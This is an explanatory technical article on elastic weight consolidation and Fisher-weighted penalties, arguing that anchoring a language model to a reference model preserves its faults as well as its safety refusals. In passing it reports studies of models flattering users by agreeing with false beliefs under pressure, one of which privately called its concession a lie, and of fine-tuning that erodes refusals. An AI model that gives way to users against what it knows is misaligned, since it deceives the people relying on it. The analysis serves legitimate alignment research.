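# Fisher-weighted anchoring penalties and the errors they preserve

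## Why models are anchored, and what can go wrong

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on new material while protecting what it learned earlier. Like related methods, it adds an anchoring penalty to training, a term that grows as the network moves away from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. EWC's penalty is stronger for the parts of the network that have more effect on the reference model's outputs. The method dates from 2016, when its test cases were digit recognition and video games. Researchers now also apply it to language models, to keep later training from weakening their refusals of dangerous requests. But a language model's earlier behaviour usually includes faults, and anchoring all of it can preserve them too.

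### Parameters, fine-tuning and forgetting

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Given an input text, it returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, and multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a complete answer. The usual notation for the probability of answer $y$ to input $x$, when the parameters have the values $\theta$, is $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Asked whether a whale is a fish, a model might put 97% on answers that amount to "no" and 3% on all others. Changing the parameters changes this distribution over answers, which determines what the model refuses, how certain it sounds and whether it gives way in an argument.

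Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives little probability to the answers in the training data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a company's support conversations. The loss on the new data doesn't depend on the old data, so if a parameter served an old skill and the new data favour a different value, the parameter moves and the old skill suffers. An abrupt decline of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, and neural networks are prone to it whenever they learn tasks one after another. Mixing the old data back in prevents it, but this requires storing the old data, and the amount grows with every task.

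The standard measure of how far fine-tuning has moved a model's answers is the KL divergence between its probability distributions before and after. KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of that distribution's probability for the answer divided by the other's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. For example, the KL divergence of a model that splits its probability 80/20 between two answers from one that splits 60/40 is about 0.09 nats, and from one that splits 99/1 about 0.43 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives somewhat different numbers, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. The calculation uses only the probabilities, so the result is the same whichever answer is true.

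### The EWC penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC at the AI company DeepMind. Their starting point was that a large network has many parameter settings that do equally well on a task. A good setting for a new task B therefore probably exists somewhere near the setting that already works for the old task A, and training can be made to look for it there. They compared the constraint to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs on the parameters that matter most to task A. In symbols, training minimises

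$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new data alone, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value in the reference model. The difference between the two values is squared, so the penalty rises faster the further a parameter moves. The Fisher weight $F_i$ sets how strongly the penalty holds parameter $i$ near its reference value. It measures how much the model's output probabilities change, on a set of inputs called the reference data, when the parameter changes slightly. The penalty strength $\lambda$ multiplies the whole sum and sets how much staying close to the reference model matters relative to learning the new task.

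If two parameters have Fisher weights of 4 and 0.01, and $\lambda$ is 1, moving the first by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss. Moving the second by the same amount adds 0.00125, which is 400 times less. Training will therefore change low-weight parameters where it can, and will move a high-weight one only if the new loss falls by enough to offset the added penalty.

Weighting the penalty unequally across parameters helps a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the image pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. With an equally stiff penalty on every parameter, it retained much of the first task but had too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, it learned the second task and retained the first. Later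 work also found a benefit from EWC. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) split a standard set of small photographs into five successive tasks and got a final accuracy of about 70% without a penalty and 85% with the best version of EWC.

### Why anchor safety training?

Developers usually teach a language model what to refuse and how to behave towards users late in training, after it has learned language and facts. Customers may then fine-tune the model for their own purposes. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on refusals. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned it on harmless material and measured how often it gave harmful replies to harmful prompts. The rate was 66% after fine-tuning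 on mathematics problems, 46% after Python code, and 6% after film reviews labelled by sentiment.

None of the three datasets contained anything dangerous, yet the damage ranged from slight to severe. A larger model with more thorough safety training may well hold up better, so the figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current products. Alssum and colleagues interpret the effect as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the customer's data as the new one. Under that interpretation, EWC applies unchanged, with the safety-trained parameters as $\theta^*$. They tried EWC and five other methods.

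Later training can also make a model less honest. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which training on carefully filtered data still made models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. One study trained models on preferences between answers, and the other trained them to imitate example answers. A developer who has worked to make a model safe and candid therefore has good reason to want later training to preserve those qualities.

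### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with what a user believes or wants even when it is false or unwise. In one test conversation from *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, correctly explained that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically. It held to that through several rounds of objections but agreed with the user on the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning at that point, it described the agreement as a lie.

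The test put 100 such false beliefs to each of several current models, with a second language model playing the stubborn user. Within five turns, the models ended up asserting the falsehood in between 25% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of cases. Within 25 turns, the range was 65% to 97%. A few points of each figure come from cases where the model did not have the right answer to begin with. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are the better guide to ordinary use, and they are high enough to matter. Tang and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the models that expose it. The correct position was still present in 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave in, so much of what needs correcting is the models' conduct rather than missing knowledge.

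Milder forms of sycophancy are close to universal. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Astra. Every model gave more arguments for the course the user was leaning towards than against it, and this tendency has not changed significantly since 2024. It is less certain that the tendency does harm. In their main experiment, with 1,500 people, talking to a sycophantic chatbot on average brought people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because the advice still contained useful information.

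The reference model used for anchoring may have become more sycophantic during preference training. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that light training of this kind increases sycophancy whenever answers that agree with a false belief in the prompt earn a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Raters who like being agreed with can produce such a reward. Sycophancy can rise even though the training objective they analysed already includes an anchor, a penalty on KL divergence from the model as it was before this training. A developer would naturally pick the resulting model as the reference model for later training.

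### Miscalibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match its record, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Miscalibration is any mismatch between the two, usually overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its odds on each. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the odds implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved nine. The odds were far off as probabilities but had some value for ranking the problems, since a problem it solved had carried higher odds than one it failed about 71% of the time.

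Research mathematics is an extreme case, and the model had chosen its own problems. On more ordinary material, the gap is smaller and depends heavily on the task. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models exam questions that include images. All eight were overconfident on average, and even Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an excess of 16 points for GPT-6 Sol and 18 for GPT-6 Luna in detecting fabricated content.

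Other results point the opposite way. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol was a tenth of a point and that Claude Fable 5 was underconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of their question types, although five of the 15 models they tested scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence.

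Task difficulty explains part of the scatter. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 slightly older models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, so the same model can need its confidence lowered on hard questions and raised on easy ones.

Developers who anchor a model seldom have these numbers. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found that none included a measure of calibration.

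### Drift and blocked corrections

Later training can go wrong by changing a model too much or too little. Drift is an unwanted change, such as when fine-tuning on mathematics stops a model from refusing requests. A correction removes an error of the reference model, such as its habit of giving way about traffic lights. An anchoring penalty is meant to prevent drift. If it also prevents a correction, the model keeps its error, and a developer who checks only whether old behaviour has survived will count that as success.

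Correction and drift can occur together. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 showed much less sycophancy and hallucination than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning excessively discouraging or moralising ones. The drop in sycophancy is a correction, while the rise in wet blanket replies looks like drift. A penalty that tied the newer model to the older one's behaviour would have pushed against both changes.

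The EWC formula does not distinguish behaviours worth keeping, such as refusals, from faults such as sycophancy. It contains the old parameters, a measure of their importance and one overall multiplier, $\lambda$. Van de Ven describes a parameter's importance as how much the network's output would change if the parameter changed a little, and an output can be sensitive to a parameter whether the output is right or wrong. Faults can therefore depend on influential parts of a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated statements of confidence in two language models to a compact set of internal components, and intervening on those components improved calibration substantially. Changing $\lambda$ strengthens or weakens the protection of refusals and sycophancy together.

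The EWC formula has no term for whether a behaviour is correct. This hardly mattered for the original digit tasks, because the network had learned each old task from correct labels and performed it well, so staying close to the old parameters mostly preserved correct behaviour. With a language model, however, the reference model's behaviour includes answers that nobody would choose to keep. Separating those from the rest requires a verdict, a judgment from some source other than the reference model's own outputs that a behaviour is correct or incorrect. Whether EWC protects an error as firmly as a correct answer depends on what $F_i$ measures.

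## What the Fisher weight measures

In statistics, Fisher information measures how much information an observation provides about an unknown parameter. EWC uses it to measure how strongly a network's output probabilities respond when one of its parameters changes. Computing it requires the reference model and a set of inputs, but not the correct answers.

### The true Fisher

Van de Ven defines the weight of parameter $i$ as

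$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\Big|_{\theta = \theta^*}\right)^2\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The outer average runs over inputs $x$ from the reference data $D$. For each input, the inner average runs over the answers $y$ that the reference model might give, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The term in brackets is the rate at which the log probability of the answer changes as the parameter changes, squared so that increases and decreases count equally. This version is called the true Fisher because the answers come from the model's own distribution.

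Suppose a model answers only one question, whether two medicines interact, and gives "yes" a probability of 80%. Its one parameter is the log odds of "yes", ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. When the parameter rises slightly, the log probability of "yes" rises at a rate of 0.2 and that of "no" falls at a rate of 0.8. The Fisher weight is the average of the squares of these rates, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the medicines interact. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.

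The inner average can cover every possible answer for an image classifier with ten classes. A language model has far too many possible answers for this, so the practical way to estimate the true Fisher is to sample some from the model. Many implementations use the dataset's labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. These labels can carry information about what is true.

### A price on changed outputs

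The Fisher weights matter because they approximate a KL divergence. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the parameters, so that the changed model has parameters $\theta^* + \delta$. The KL divergence between the old model and the changed one, averaged over the reference inputs, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta^* + \delta}(y \mid x)\big]$$

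For a small $\delta$, a Taylor expansion replaces the second logarithm with its value at $\theta^*$, a slope term and a curvature term:

$$\log p_{\theta^* + \delta}(y \mid x) \approx \log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here $g$ is the list of first derivatives of the log probability and $H$ the table of its second derivatives, both at $\theta^*$. The values at $\theta^*$ cancel in the KL formula. The slope term averages to zero:

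$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}}[g] = \sum_y p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

In words, the probabilities always add up to one, so what some answers gain others must lose. In the medicines example the average slope is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The curvature table can be written as $H = \nabla^2 p / p - g g^\top$, and its first part averages to zero for the same reason. What remains is

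$$\mathrm{KL}(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\, \delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}}\big[g g^\top\big]$$

The weights in EWC are the diagonal entries of the full Fisher matrix $F$, so the EWC penalty is roughly $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. With $\lambda = 1$, a change that moves the old outputs by one nat has to lower the new loss by at least one nat to be worth making. The slope term vanishes because the answers come from the model itself, so the derivation doesn't require the reference model to be good at anything.

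The approximation is close only for small changes. If the log odds in the example fall by 0.1, the formula gives 0.00080 nats and the exact divergence is 0.00082. For a change of 2 in either direction, the formula gives 0.32, but the exact figure is 0.42 if the log odds fall, taking "yes" from 80% to 35%, and 0.21 if they rise, taking "yes" to 97%. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the same expansion to study how fine-tuning breaks refusals, and warn that a fixed Fisher matrix describes a model only very near its old parameters. The matrix changes during training, but the standard EWC penalty keeps the Fisher weights it started with.

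Even so, Fisher-weighted movement does track forgetting in practice. *MixSD* (2026), a study of how to add knowledge to language models, compared two predictors of forgetting across about 40 checkpoints at each of three model sizes. The plain distance the parameters had moved correlated only weakly with forgetting (0.02 to 0.34). Movement along Fisher-sensitive directions correlated more strongly (0.56 to 0.82), even with only a diagonal, label-based estimate of the Fisher. Springer and colleagues got a more mixed result when they computed $\delta^\top F \delta$ for two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets. When they trained all the parameters, the score was higher for most of the datasets that made the models harmful than for the harmless ones. The score showed no such clear pattern under LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

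### What the diagonal leaves out

A model with seven billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which no computer can store. EWC keeps only the seven billion entries on the diagonal and treats the rest as zero, which discards the information about how parameters act in combination.

Suppose the log odds in the medicines example were the sum of two parameters, each with a Fisher weight of 0.16. Raising one by 0.5 and lowering the other by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 0.04. Lowering both by 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.08 under the full matrix, but the diagonal penalty is still 0.04. This gap grows with the number of parameters that move the output in the same direction. If the log odds were the sum of a thousand parameters and each fell by 0.001, the log odds would again fall by 1, but the diagonal penalty would be a thousandth of the full-matrix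 penalty.

How much this matters in a real network depends on how its parameters interact. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues report an R² of 0.887 for the diagonal approximation against the full Fisher on LLaMA-3-8B, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* finds that forgetting concentrates in a few patterns of change in the old task's predictions, and argues that penalties on parameters can miss them. An EWC penalty can therefore badly misestimate how much the outputs have changed. The off-diagonal entries it omits contain no more information about correct answers than the entries it keeps, so restoring them would only make the penalty a better measure of change.

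### The Bayesian reading

Kirkpatrick and colleagues arrived at the penalty by another route, and an assumption about correctness enters there. In Bayesian inference, the parameters are unknown quantities, and data make some values more probable than others. The distribution over parameters after seeing the data is called the posterior. For two independent datasets, $D_A$ from the old task and $D_B$ from the new one, Bayes' rule gives

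$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on the new data. The last term does not depend on $\theta$. The middle term is the posterior from the old task, which serves as the prior for the new one and contains all the information from the old data.

Nobody can compute that posterior for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a bell curve centered on the old parameters. The higher a parameter's Fisher weight, the narrower the curve is along that parameter. The logarithm of a bell curve is a quadratic function, and reversing its sign gives the EWC penalty.

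The assumption concerns the peak, $\theta^*$. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the old parameters as the centre of "a region of low error for task A", where error means disagreement with task A's labels. So the Bayesian argument justifies staying near $\theta^*$ if those parameters are the best fit to the old data and the old data are worth fitting. Training can achieve a good fit, but whether the data are worth fitting has to be judged from outside the calculation.

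If the example answer agrees with the user in 900 of 1,000 training conversations where the user states a false belief, a one-parameter model fits the data best by agreeing 90% of the time. The precision of the posterior (the inverse of its variance) is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90. In terms of probability, the posterior places 95% of its mass on agreement rates between 88% and 92%. If 900 of the answers had instead corrected the user, the posterior would peak at 10% agreement, but its precision would still be 90. The next round of training would therefore start with an equally firm prior in either case. Shapira and colleagues showed that raters who like being agreed with can produce sycophantic training signals.

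The Bayesian reading has a further weakness for models trained on human preferences. Preference training maximises a predicted reward, so the resulting parameters need not maximise any posterior given a dataset of answers. The KL derivation still applies because it holds at any parameter values. A developer who anchors to such a model can therefore still penalise changes to it, but lacks the Bayesian reason for doing so.

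### Importance, confidence, fit and truth

People often call a parameter with a high Fisher weight "important", but this doesn't mean that its effect on the model is good. A parameter's importance depends on the inputs in the reference data. For example, a parameter that governs how a model responds to objections has a high weight if the data contain arguments with users, but its weight may be close to zero if they contain only Python code.

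Confidence is a property of an answer, such as the 80% that the model gave to "yes". In this example, a more confident answer has a lower Fisher weight. If the model had given "yes" 99%, the weight would be 0.01 instead of 0.16, because a small shift in the log odds would then barely change the probabilities.

Fit to labels measures how closely a network's answers agree with a dataset. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) gave random wrong labels to 10% of the training images in a standard collection and trained a network until it fit every label, which made it wrong about one training image in ten. Whether an answer is true depends on what the photographs show, or on whether the medicines interact, not on the network or the dataset.

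### Two worlds, one penalty

The separation between importance and truth supports a more general argument. Imagine two worlds that contain the same reference model and the same question about the medicines. In one world the medicines interact, and in the other they do not. A developer in each world is considering the same change, which lowers the log odds of "yes" by 0.5 and so takes its probability from 80% to 71%. The argument then goes:

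1. The true-Fisher penalty depends only on the reference model, the reference inputs, the new parameter values and $\lambda$.
2. All of these are the same in both worlds.
3. The penalty is therefore the same in both worlds.
4. A penalty that favoured correct behaviour would charge more where "yes" is right than where it is wrong.
5. So the true-Fisher penalty does not favour correct behaviour.

The numbers below illustrate this for the change in question. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true answer, so lower is better.

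| | Medicines interact | Medicines do not interact |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss before the change | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| Log loss after the change | 0.345 | 1.231 |
| Effect of the change | 0.122 worse | 0.378 better |
| Penalty, with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The Taylor expansion of the log loss explains the pattern. The slope term raises the loss by 0.10 if the medicines interact and lowers it by 0.40 if they do not. The curvature term adds 0.02 in both cases. In this simple model, the truth affects only the slope, so the penalty, which consists only of the curvature, is the same whether or not the medicines interact.

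The claim about what the penalty depends on is true by definition for the true Fisher, but fails for versions that use labels. Even with the true Fisher, a developer has some room to bring in outside judgment. Tuning $\lambda$ on questions with known answers achieves little, because $\lambda$ scales the whole penalty. Choosing the reference inputs is a better way to do it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures sensitivity on harmful prompts paired with refusals, which focuses the estimate on behaviour that developers mostly want to keep. But on any inputs the developer chooses, the true Fisher treats the model's mistakes the same way as the rest of its behaviour.

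One objection is that the worlds could not share a model. If the medicines did not interact, the pharmacology literature would read differently, and training on it would have produced a different model. This is a fair point about well-documented facts. It shows that a model's answers are evidence of the truth, and that holding a mostly accurate model in place will mostly preserve accurate answers. It doesn't show that the penalty distinguishes inaccurate answers from accurate ones. A world where arithmetic has different true answers is inconceivable, but the argument works just as well with two questions in one world. Suppose a model gives 80% to a right answer on one question and 80% to a wrong answer on the other. If both respond to the parameters in the same way, they contribute equally to the penalty.

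Another objection is that, empirically, Fisher weights might happen to be higher for correct behaviour. Bernstein and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they kept only the directions in parameter space with the highest Fisher information, one layer at a time. In several settings, the network kept most of its ordinary accuracy but lost wrong labels it had memorised. It also returned to the true label on some of the mislabelled images, at a rate well above chance. If errors generally lay in low-Fisher directions, EWC would leave them relatively free to change.

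Bernstein and colleagues' explanation for this finding limits how widely it applies. The Fisher matrix is an average over examples, so a feature that helps with thousands of images contributes to it thousands of times, while a quirk that stores one wrong label contributes once. High Fisher information therefore marks widely shared structure, which in their data was correct, while the errors were isolated. The separation between the two was clearest when they computed the matrix from correctly labelled images alone, and across the network as a whole it broke down when they included the mislabelled images. A tendency to agree with users shows up in a great many conversations, so by the same reasoning it should resemble the shared structure more than the isolated mistakes. This extrapolates from image classifiers and small transformers, but it suggests that the penalty would probably preserve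 sycophancy.

### From change to degradation

Safety researchers often describe the same quantity in stronger terms. Batra and colleagues (ICML workshop *Continual Adaptation at Scale*, 2026) state that, under a second-order approximation, the alignment degradation caused by an update $\delta$ "equals exactly" $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F_A \delta$, where $F_A$ is the Fisher matrix computed on alignment data. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, their predicted and actual degradation agreed with an R² of 0.991.

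The right-hand side of that equation is the approximate KL divergence derived above, which measures change. Calling it degradation takes a further assumption, and Springer and colleagues, who use an equation of the same form, set theirs out in full. They define a model's utility for a skill as the average log probability it gives to ideal answers. The loss of utility after an update is then

$$\Delta u = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{ideal}}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta^* + \delta}(y \mid x)\big]$$

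This has the form of the KL divergence, except that the answers come from the ideal distribution instead of the model's. Springer and colleagues remove this difference by assuming that the two distributions are identical, a condition they call skill optimality. Under this assumption, every departure from the model's answers is also a departure from the ideal ones.

In the medicines example, the change from 80% to 71% made the log loss 0.122 nats worse in one world and 0.378 nats better in the other. If the first world has a probability of 80% and the second 20%, the probabilities the model assigns, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.122 − 0.2 × 0.378, or about 0.022 nats worse. This is the exact KL divergence for the change. KL divergence from the reference model is therefore the expected increase in log loss if the reference model's probabilities are right. An overconfident model's probabilities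 are wrong, so the estimate is unreliable for such a model.

Springer and colleagues call their assumption idealised and show that a weaker one is enough for their main results. The weaker version requires that any small update reduce utility by at least $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, up to a term that shrinks with the cube of the update's size. The model no longer has to be perfect, but the assumption still rules out any model that a small update could improve, including one with an error that small steps could correct. Along an improving direction, utility would rise in proportion to the size of the step, and the inequality would fail for small enough steps.

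What Batra and colleagues' close fit shows also depends on what "degradation" means. If it means divergence from the aligned model, the equation requires only the Taylor expansion, and an R² of 0.991 is good evidence that the expansion works. If it means worse answers by an independent standard, the equation holds only if the slope of that standard is also zero at the old parameters, as it is in Springer and colleagues' analysis.

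Other papers differ in how openly they make this step. *Active Learning for Continual Learning* (2025) says that altering a parameter with high Fisher information hinders performance, and states the premise that the model's distribution at the true parameters is the real one. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) describes Fisher-weighted movement as movement in "alignment-critical directions". *When Safety Routing Breaks* refers more carefully to "local deviation" from the model's refusal behaviour.

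For refusals, the difference in wording may have little practical effect. Before fine-tuning, the two models that Springer and colleagues tested scored 1.24 and 1.11 for harmfulness on 520 harmful requests, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). With so little room for improvement, almost any large change is for the worse. Sycophancy is different because the models that Tang and colleagues tested gave way to users so often that a large change in how they respond to pressure could easily be an improvement. The formula would still count that change as degradation.

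## How firmly errors are protected

With the true Fisher, EWC protects an error exactly as firmly as a correct answer if the model is equally confident in both and both respond to the parameters in the same way. However, most EWC code computes the penalty weights from the labels in a dataset. EWC can then protect an error thousands of times more or less firmly than a correct answer, depending on the method.

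### One answer at 99% confidence

Suppose the model in the medicines example gives "yes" a probability of 99%, and its one parameter is still the log odds of "yes". Let $p$ be that probability, and let the label $y$ be 1 if the dataset's answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The log probability of the labelled answer then changes at a rate of $y - p$ as the parameter rises. The empirical Fisher squares this rate, while the true Fisher averages the squares for both answers, using the model's own probabilities. The question contributes these amounts to the Fisher weight:

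| | Formula | 99% "yes", label "yes" | 99% "yes", label "no" | 50% "yes", either label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True Fisher | $p(1-p)$ | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |
| Empirical Fisher | $(y-p)^2$ | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.25 |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the penalty strength $\lambda$ can rescale a whole row. If the label is true, the model is right in the first column of numbers and wrong in the second. The true Fisher is 0.0099 in both cases, so the claim of equal protection is exactly right. The empirical Fisher gives the confident error about 9,800 times the weight of the confident correct answer.

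With the true Fisher, an answer at 50% gets 25 times the weight of one at 99%, so the penalty resists a given shift in log odds most where the model is least certain. A confident answer also has further to move before it flips. Wrong answers tend to be less confident, so they get more protection on average. For example, if a calibrated model gives half its answers with 99% confidence and half with 60%, the average weight is 0.23 for its wrong answers, more than twice the 0.10 for its right ones. This difference comes only from confidence, since right and wrong answers at 60% both get a weight of 0.24.

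### Why labels reverse the balance

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, gives a derivation that explains the factor of 9,800. Suppose a developer wants the loss on every old example to stay where it was, and penalises the square of any change in it. For small parameter changes, the loss on example $n$ changes by about $g_n^\top \delta$, where $g_n$ is the slope of that loss and $\delta$ the change in the parameters. The average of the squares is

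$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} (g_n^\top \delta)^2 = \delta^\top \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n g_n^\top\Big)\,\delta$$

The matrix in brackets is the empirical Fisher. EWC with the empirical Fisher therefore penalizes changes in each old example's loss, even when that loss ought to fall.

When a model is 99% confident in "yes", its loss is 0.01 if it is right and 4.6 if it is wrong. Lowering the log odds of "yes" by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.001 if the model is right and reduces it by about 0.1 if the model is wrong, a change about a hundred times larger. The penalty depends on the square of the change, which removes the sign, so it is about 10,000 times larger for the improvement than for the deterioration.

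*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not an estimate of the true Fisher from data, because the labels do not come from the model's own distribution. The two agree if the model can represent the process that produced the labels and has seen enough data to recover it. In the example, they agree when the labels are "yes" for 99 out of 100 questions that the model answers "yes" with 99% confidence. The average of the empirical contributions is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, the same as the true Fisher, and the single disagreement accounts for 99% of the total. If only 80 of the 100 labels are "yes", the average rises to 0.196, about 20 times the true Fisher. Overconfidence therefore increases the empirical Fisher weight of the parameters that produce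 it.

Kunstner and colleagues consider the conditions under which the empirical Fisher matches the true one unlikely in deep learning, and high accuracy does not guarantee them. In small classification problems they constructed, the two matched poorly even at the best-fitting parameters, although the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time. In the problem where the two did match, the classifier was right only 73% of the time. The paper is mainly about using the Fisher matrix to choose training steps, but it notes that others have re-implemented EWC with the empirical version. Saving computation is a weak reason to do so, because drawing one answer per input from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

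A developer can estimate a language model's true Fisher by accident, using code written for the empirical Fisher. This happens when the reference data are prompts with answers sampled from the reference model itself, because the labels then follow the model's distribution.

### What EWC code computes

Papers that use EWC rarely explain how they computed the weights. Van de Ven found five methods in use and compared them on two image benchmarks, tuning $\lambda$ separately for each method. On Split CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs divided into five tasks, the results were:

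| Method | Answers used for each image | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.91% | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 images per task | The same, on a random subset of images | 84.57% | 668 s |
| Sampled | One answer drawn from the model | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical | The label | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Batched empirical | The label, with slopes added up over a batch of images before squaring | 83.38% | 667 s |
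| No penalty | None | 69.53% | 627 s |

The first three methods compute or estimate the true Fisher. The last penalty in the table, the batched empirical version, is probably the most common in continual learning research, because the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use it. It seems to be popular because standard software makes it much easier to get the summed slope for a batch than the slope for each example.

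The exact method's 1.6-point advantage over the empirical one may partly be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.7. On Split MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, all five methods reached about 99%, but the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A $\lambda$ copied from another paper can therefore give a much weaker or stronger penalty than intended. Van de Ven recommends the exact computation, on fewer examples if necessary.

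Wiest also found no clear difference between sampled and empirical weights on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, or on a series of language tasks. Benchmarks like these mostly measure how well correct behaviour survives, so researchers who use them have little reason to care which estimator they choose. But depending on that choice, how firmly the penalty protects a confident error can differ by a factor of thousands.

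Label-based weights remain common with large pretrained models. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the true Fisher and then substitutes the empirical one "for computational efficiency", even though van de Ven is a co-author. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes the empirical version as the standard choice for measuring parameter importance. It also proposes a substitute that takes even less computation, the running average of squared slopes that common training algorithms already keep. In tests across five applications, this substitute performed about as well as the empirical Fisher. Like the batched version, it combines the slopes within a batch before squaring them.

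Combining slopes before squaring affects systematic errors because it increases the relative contribution of slopes that point the same way. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, write an empirical Fisher weight as the variance of the slope across examples plus the square of its average. In a batch of 128 examples, slopes that point the same way add up while those that point in different directions largely cancel, so the variance becomes 128 times smaller relative to the squared average.

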